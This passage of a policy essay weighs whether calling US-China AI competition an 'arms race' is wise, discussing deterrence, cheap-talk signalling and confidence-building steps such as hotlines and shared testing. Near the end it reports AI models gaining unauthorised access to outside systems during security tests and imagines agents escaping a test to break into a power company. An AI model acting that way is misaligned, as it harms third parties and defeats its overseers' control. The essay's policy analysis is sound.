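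Recent events favour the shorter forecast. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. If AI does gain that ability, the uncertainty may continue after AGI arrives, because governments would have to guess what each rival's next model could do.

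### Deterring each other

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states should deter each other from building superintelligence. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that discourages nuclear war. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that came close to superintelligence would expect rivals to disable its project. The rivals might start with secret sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try to build superintelligence.

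This argument supports taking the rivalry seriously, but not racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" ranked death above communist rule. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they write that if several powers took that gamble, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

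Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but doubt that it would last. Bombing data centres does not stop researchers from improving algorithms, and better algorithms would eventually let a state do without the largest data centres. States would also protect their projects better, and once spies and hackers could no longer get in, missiles would be the only remaining threat. One side might then fire them after mistaking an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project. Deterrence would also require every government to understand the arrangement and believe in it.

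They do not reject the idea, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. Deterrence might give diplomats time to negotiate, but if it made the two sides more hostile, they might stop cooperating.

Both deterrence and the Manhattan Trap depend on states being willing to attack a rival's AI project. If they are willing, deterrence might work, but a country that races also runs a grave risk of war. If they aren't, racing is less likely to start a war, but the threat meant to prevent a race is empty. So people who support racing with deterrence as a safety net have to explain why rivals would believe the threat but keep racing anyway.

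### Competing and calling it an arms race

A country can compete hard over AI without calling it an arms race. Katzke and Futerman note that most American politicians have wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, and argue that this need not include a race to superintelligence. A government could subsidise chip factories, train engineers and help businesses adopt AI, while agreeing with its rival that neither will build superintelligence for now.

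Amodei, for example, wants democracies to stay ahead, but at a speed that leaves time for safety work. In January 2026 he opposed selling chips or chipmaking tools to China and said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. That June his company argued that people should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

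Kreps wants fast development but objects to the idea of a secret weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect intense rivalry but warn against an uncontrolled race. Of the defenders discussed here, only Aschenbrenner and the commission recommend something close to an arms race. Their policies would need money, computing power and tight security, but a government can provide these without promising victory.

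The complacency argument is the only one that gives a reason to use the phrase "arms race." Its supporters would have to show that officials would neglect real threats without the phrase, and that the benefit of alerting those officials outweighs the harm of alarming Beijing. They have shown neither. They could also get much of the benefit by telling officials plainly what a rival's AI can do.

People can also call the competition an arms race because they want to end it. Allan Krass wrote in 1985 that verification of nuclear treaties rested on a shared recognition of "the futility and danger of the arms race". He was warning against racing, whereas an official who promises to win the AI race uses almost the same words to recommend it.

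## Would different language help?

Critics of race framing have suggested several alternatives, some meant to reassure rival governments and others to change what voters and politicians at home will accept. Foreign officials have more reason than voters to doubt the new language, since a rival that intended to race would also want to sound friendly.

### Other ways to describe AI development

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing the rush to build powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration, emphasizing benefits that countries can share. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh described his ideal as a "globally cooperative venture" in which people around the world are convinced they will share the benefits. He also listed a joint AGI project and a global agreement on benefits as ideas to work on. Without a project or agreement of that kind, people would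 have little reason to expect a share, because a government that promises to share the benefits can change its mind once it has them.

Each side also has to know what the other believes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that people may think their interests conflict more than they do, and recommends making the gains from cooperation common knowledge. In a trust dilemma, American officials have to see that mutual restraint would be best and know that Chinese officials see it too.

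Arbel and Tokson would keep the idea of American leadership but define it as building AI that is "genuinely more useful, capable, reliable, and safe". Governments would weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as they do for medicines or cars, instead of treating every rule as a delay. This could appeal to politicians who would never give up on leading. It probably wouldn't reassure Chinese officials, who would still hear that America intended to lead, but it would do some good if it persuaded Congress that safety tests improve American products.

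*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology published in June by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, offers a wider choice of alternatives. Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, recommends aviation as a model because airlines treat safety as part of the business. According to the Bennett School, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the special envoys for the Paris summit, want policy to focus on practical results and public benefit.

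Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the anthology, prefers a comparison with the space race because diplomacy turned that dangerous rivalry into a set of rules, Computer Weekly reports. The Outer Space Treaty is evidence for her view, but the Trump administration used the same comparison in its AI Action Plan to argue for winning. *Against the new space race* objects that such rhetoric encourages zero-sum thinking and pressures governments to regulate less. Politicians who borrow Harding's comparison can't control whether people think of the diplomacy or the rivalry.

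Aleksei Turobov, the project's research lead, makes the most practical suggestion. He thinks countries should judge each other's rules by the protection they give, not by whether they match. He calls this *functional equivalence*. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and finds that their priorities are converging. On transparency, for example, APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on human officials to authorise decisions made with AI. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov argues that all three approaches let people examine and contest an AI system's decisions.

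This could be useful to the United States and China, since neither will copy the other's laws. China Daily has published a similar proposal for shared baselines in safety science without harmonised rules. But most of the priorities Turobov found, such as data protection and retraining workers, have little to do with a contest over frontier AI. Somebody also has to decide whether two different rules give equal protection. If Chinese officials tested a model in secret, Americans could not tell whether the test was as strict as their own.

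### Why a rival might not believe it

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff and nobody can hold the sender to it. Suppose state B will hold back if it believes that A will, and will race otherwise. Under the payoffs in the table near the start of this account, A gets 4 if B believes its promise to hold back and 2 if both race. This is true whether A is in a trust dilemma and means to keep its promise, or in a prisoner's dilemma and means to break it. Honest and dishonest states therefore gain equally from sounding peaceful, so B can't tell from A's language which kind of state A is.

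A step can distinguish an honest state from a dishonest one only if the dishonest state would lose more by taking it. In this example, a state that means to hold back must lose less than 2 by taking the step, and one that means to race must lose more than 2. A lavish summit fails this test because it costs both the same. Opening a data centre to inspectors might pass, because a state with a secret project inside has much more to lose.

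Even if dropping victory speeches did signal restraint, the signal would weaken as more governments followed the advice. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of racing countries and 70 per cent of restrained ones made such speeches, so an official who heard no speech would raise his estimate of the chance that the other country was restrained from 60 to 82 per cent. Once racing countries learned to drop the speeches as often as restrained ones did, his estimate would stay at 60 per cent when he heard no speech.

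American wording may also have little influence on China's plans. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the stronger race narratives come almost entirely from the West. If so, Chinese planners did not get their goals from American slogans and would not drop them because the slogans changed. They would also still have to respond to US chip controls. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that at the September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". Less than two months later, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again.

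### Beijing's criticism of race language

Chinese officials and state media make many of the same arguments as Western critics, and have used those arguments to reject an American proposal to slow down. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen (2026) quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build.

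Beijing had a fair objection, because Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead. But neither government offered a slowdown on better terms. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that Trump had in effect sided with Beijing against restraint. (SCSP is an American organisation that studies technological competition.)

China has competitive aims too. Lonergan notes that its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". The Global Times article that criticised the American "race mind-set" also quoted an analyst who boasted of China's "growing technological strength". Another Global Times article, *Why is China's posture on AI co-op gaining global appeal?* (2026), presents AI cooperation as a sign of China's rising influence. In *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a column for the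 state news agency Xinhua, Shao (2026) calls the United States and China "natural partners" and describes China as the undisputed hub for turning inventions into mass-produced goods.

Cooperative language can also serve a country's interests. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that AI was not a "monopoly of great powers" and asked for a non-discriminatory environment for its development, according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026). Such an environment would presumably include an end to American chip controls. A column republished by Jewish World Review says Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of power and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. American critics treat this diplomacy as a competitive move, as in Wong and Fedasiuk's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026).

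The argument against race language may be useful to the Chinese government, but that doesn't make it wrong. In his Beijing Review article, Edemilson Paraná admits that the rivalry is real, and many Western scholars would accept his claim that race language is "not politically neutral." Because Americans now hear this argument from Chinese state media, however, an American politician who adopts it risks being accused of repeating Chinese propaganda, as Bernie Sanders was.

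Beijing also seems to want more than different language. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that China wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. American officials could describe AI as a shared challenge without offering China that seat.

### Steps that don't depend on trust

Confidence-building measures usually rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to CNAS (2021). The table compares several such steps with softer language.

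| Step | Cost to a state that secretly means to race | How its rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Softer language | Almost none | It couldn't |
| Incident hotline | Some embarrassment | Compare the calls with incidents that become public |
| Advance notice of large tests or exercises | Some loss of surprise | Compare the notices with what its spies find |
| Shared testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Try the methods on its own models |
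| Limits on specific military uses | Weapons or tactics it wanted | Very difficult when the limit concerns software |

A hotline commits a government to so little that agreeing to one reveals little about its intentions. It is still worth having, because even governments that intend to keep racing want to avoid a war started by an accident. Lonergan evaluates the September 2026 arrangements as a way to lower the risk that a crisis escalates by mistake.

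Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du take the same approach in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They accept that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that the United States can still benefit from cooperating on safety without slowing down, sharing its best models or trusting China. Their main example is a cyber incident caused by AI, which both countries want to contain before it spreads through shared software and supply chains. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Singer similarly rejects both waiting for a comprehensive treaty and refusing to talk.

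This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on which game the two countries are playing. But a hotline would achieve less than many critics of race framing want, because it wouldn't stop laboratories from cutting corners to stay ahead. Zhang and Du also recognise that reporting a failure harms whoever reports it, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Chinese officials may be especially reluctant to report failures because, as Lonergan notes, they see AI as a possible threat to the party's rule as well as to international security.

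Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. This is not far-fetched, since Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. An American official could phone to say it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. The call would be much more convincing if it came before the Chinese had noticed the break-in, and if the caller said which servers the agents were using and when engineers would shut them down, because Chinese investigators could check both.

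Lawfare suggests building on two Cold War agreements, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Under the latter, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents and to give notice of missile launches towards each other's territory. The AI equivalent might be notice before a large military exercise with autonomous drones, which the other side could otherwise mistake for an attack. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments also exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do, though the updates would be harder to confirm than the locations, which are easy to check.

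Shared testing methods could prevent accidents directly. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank, says that ways to test models for dangerous abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could share. Because developers can also learn from such tests how to build those abilities, it favours techniques that add far more safety than capability, for example one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to use their judgement, and suspicious ones would find reasons not to share.

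Limits on specific military uses of AI would reveal more about a state's intentions than different language would, because a state that wanted those uses would have to give them up. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear forces than on other uses of AI or other nuclear issues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because attackers can hide who they are and whether they used AI.

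### When words help

Agreeing to a statement is sometimes diplomatically difficult for a government. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to visibly differ from a partner. That made the statement more informative than a friendly speech, even though it required neither country to give up anything it was known to want.

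Actions can also need explaining. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A government that moved its drones back from a border or switched off a group of AI agents could be misread in the same way. If it had said beforehand what it would do and why, its rival could compare the action with the explanation. Kennedy combined explanation and action in June 1963, when he used a conciliatory speech to announce that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

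Precise language makes cooperation easier. A promise to develop AI for the benefit of all is too vague for anyone to say exactly when a government has broken it. A promise to report within 24 hours whenever a company's AI agents enter the other country's networks is easier to check, because the other country may discover the intrusion itself. Each prompt report would make the next one easier to believe, and a missed report would be a warning. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact to go further, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September needs the same precision. Until their officials define an incident and set a deadline for reporting one, either government could stay silent about an accident and still claim to have kept its word.
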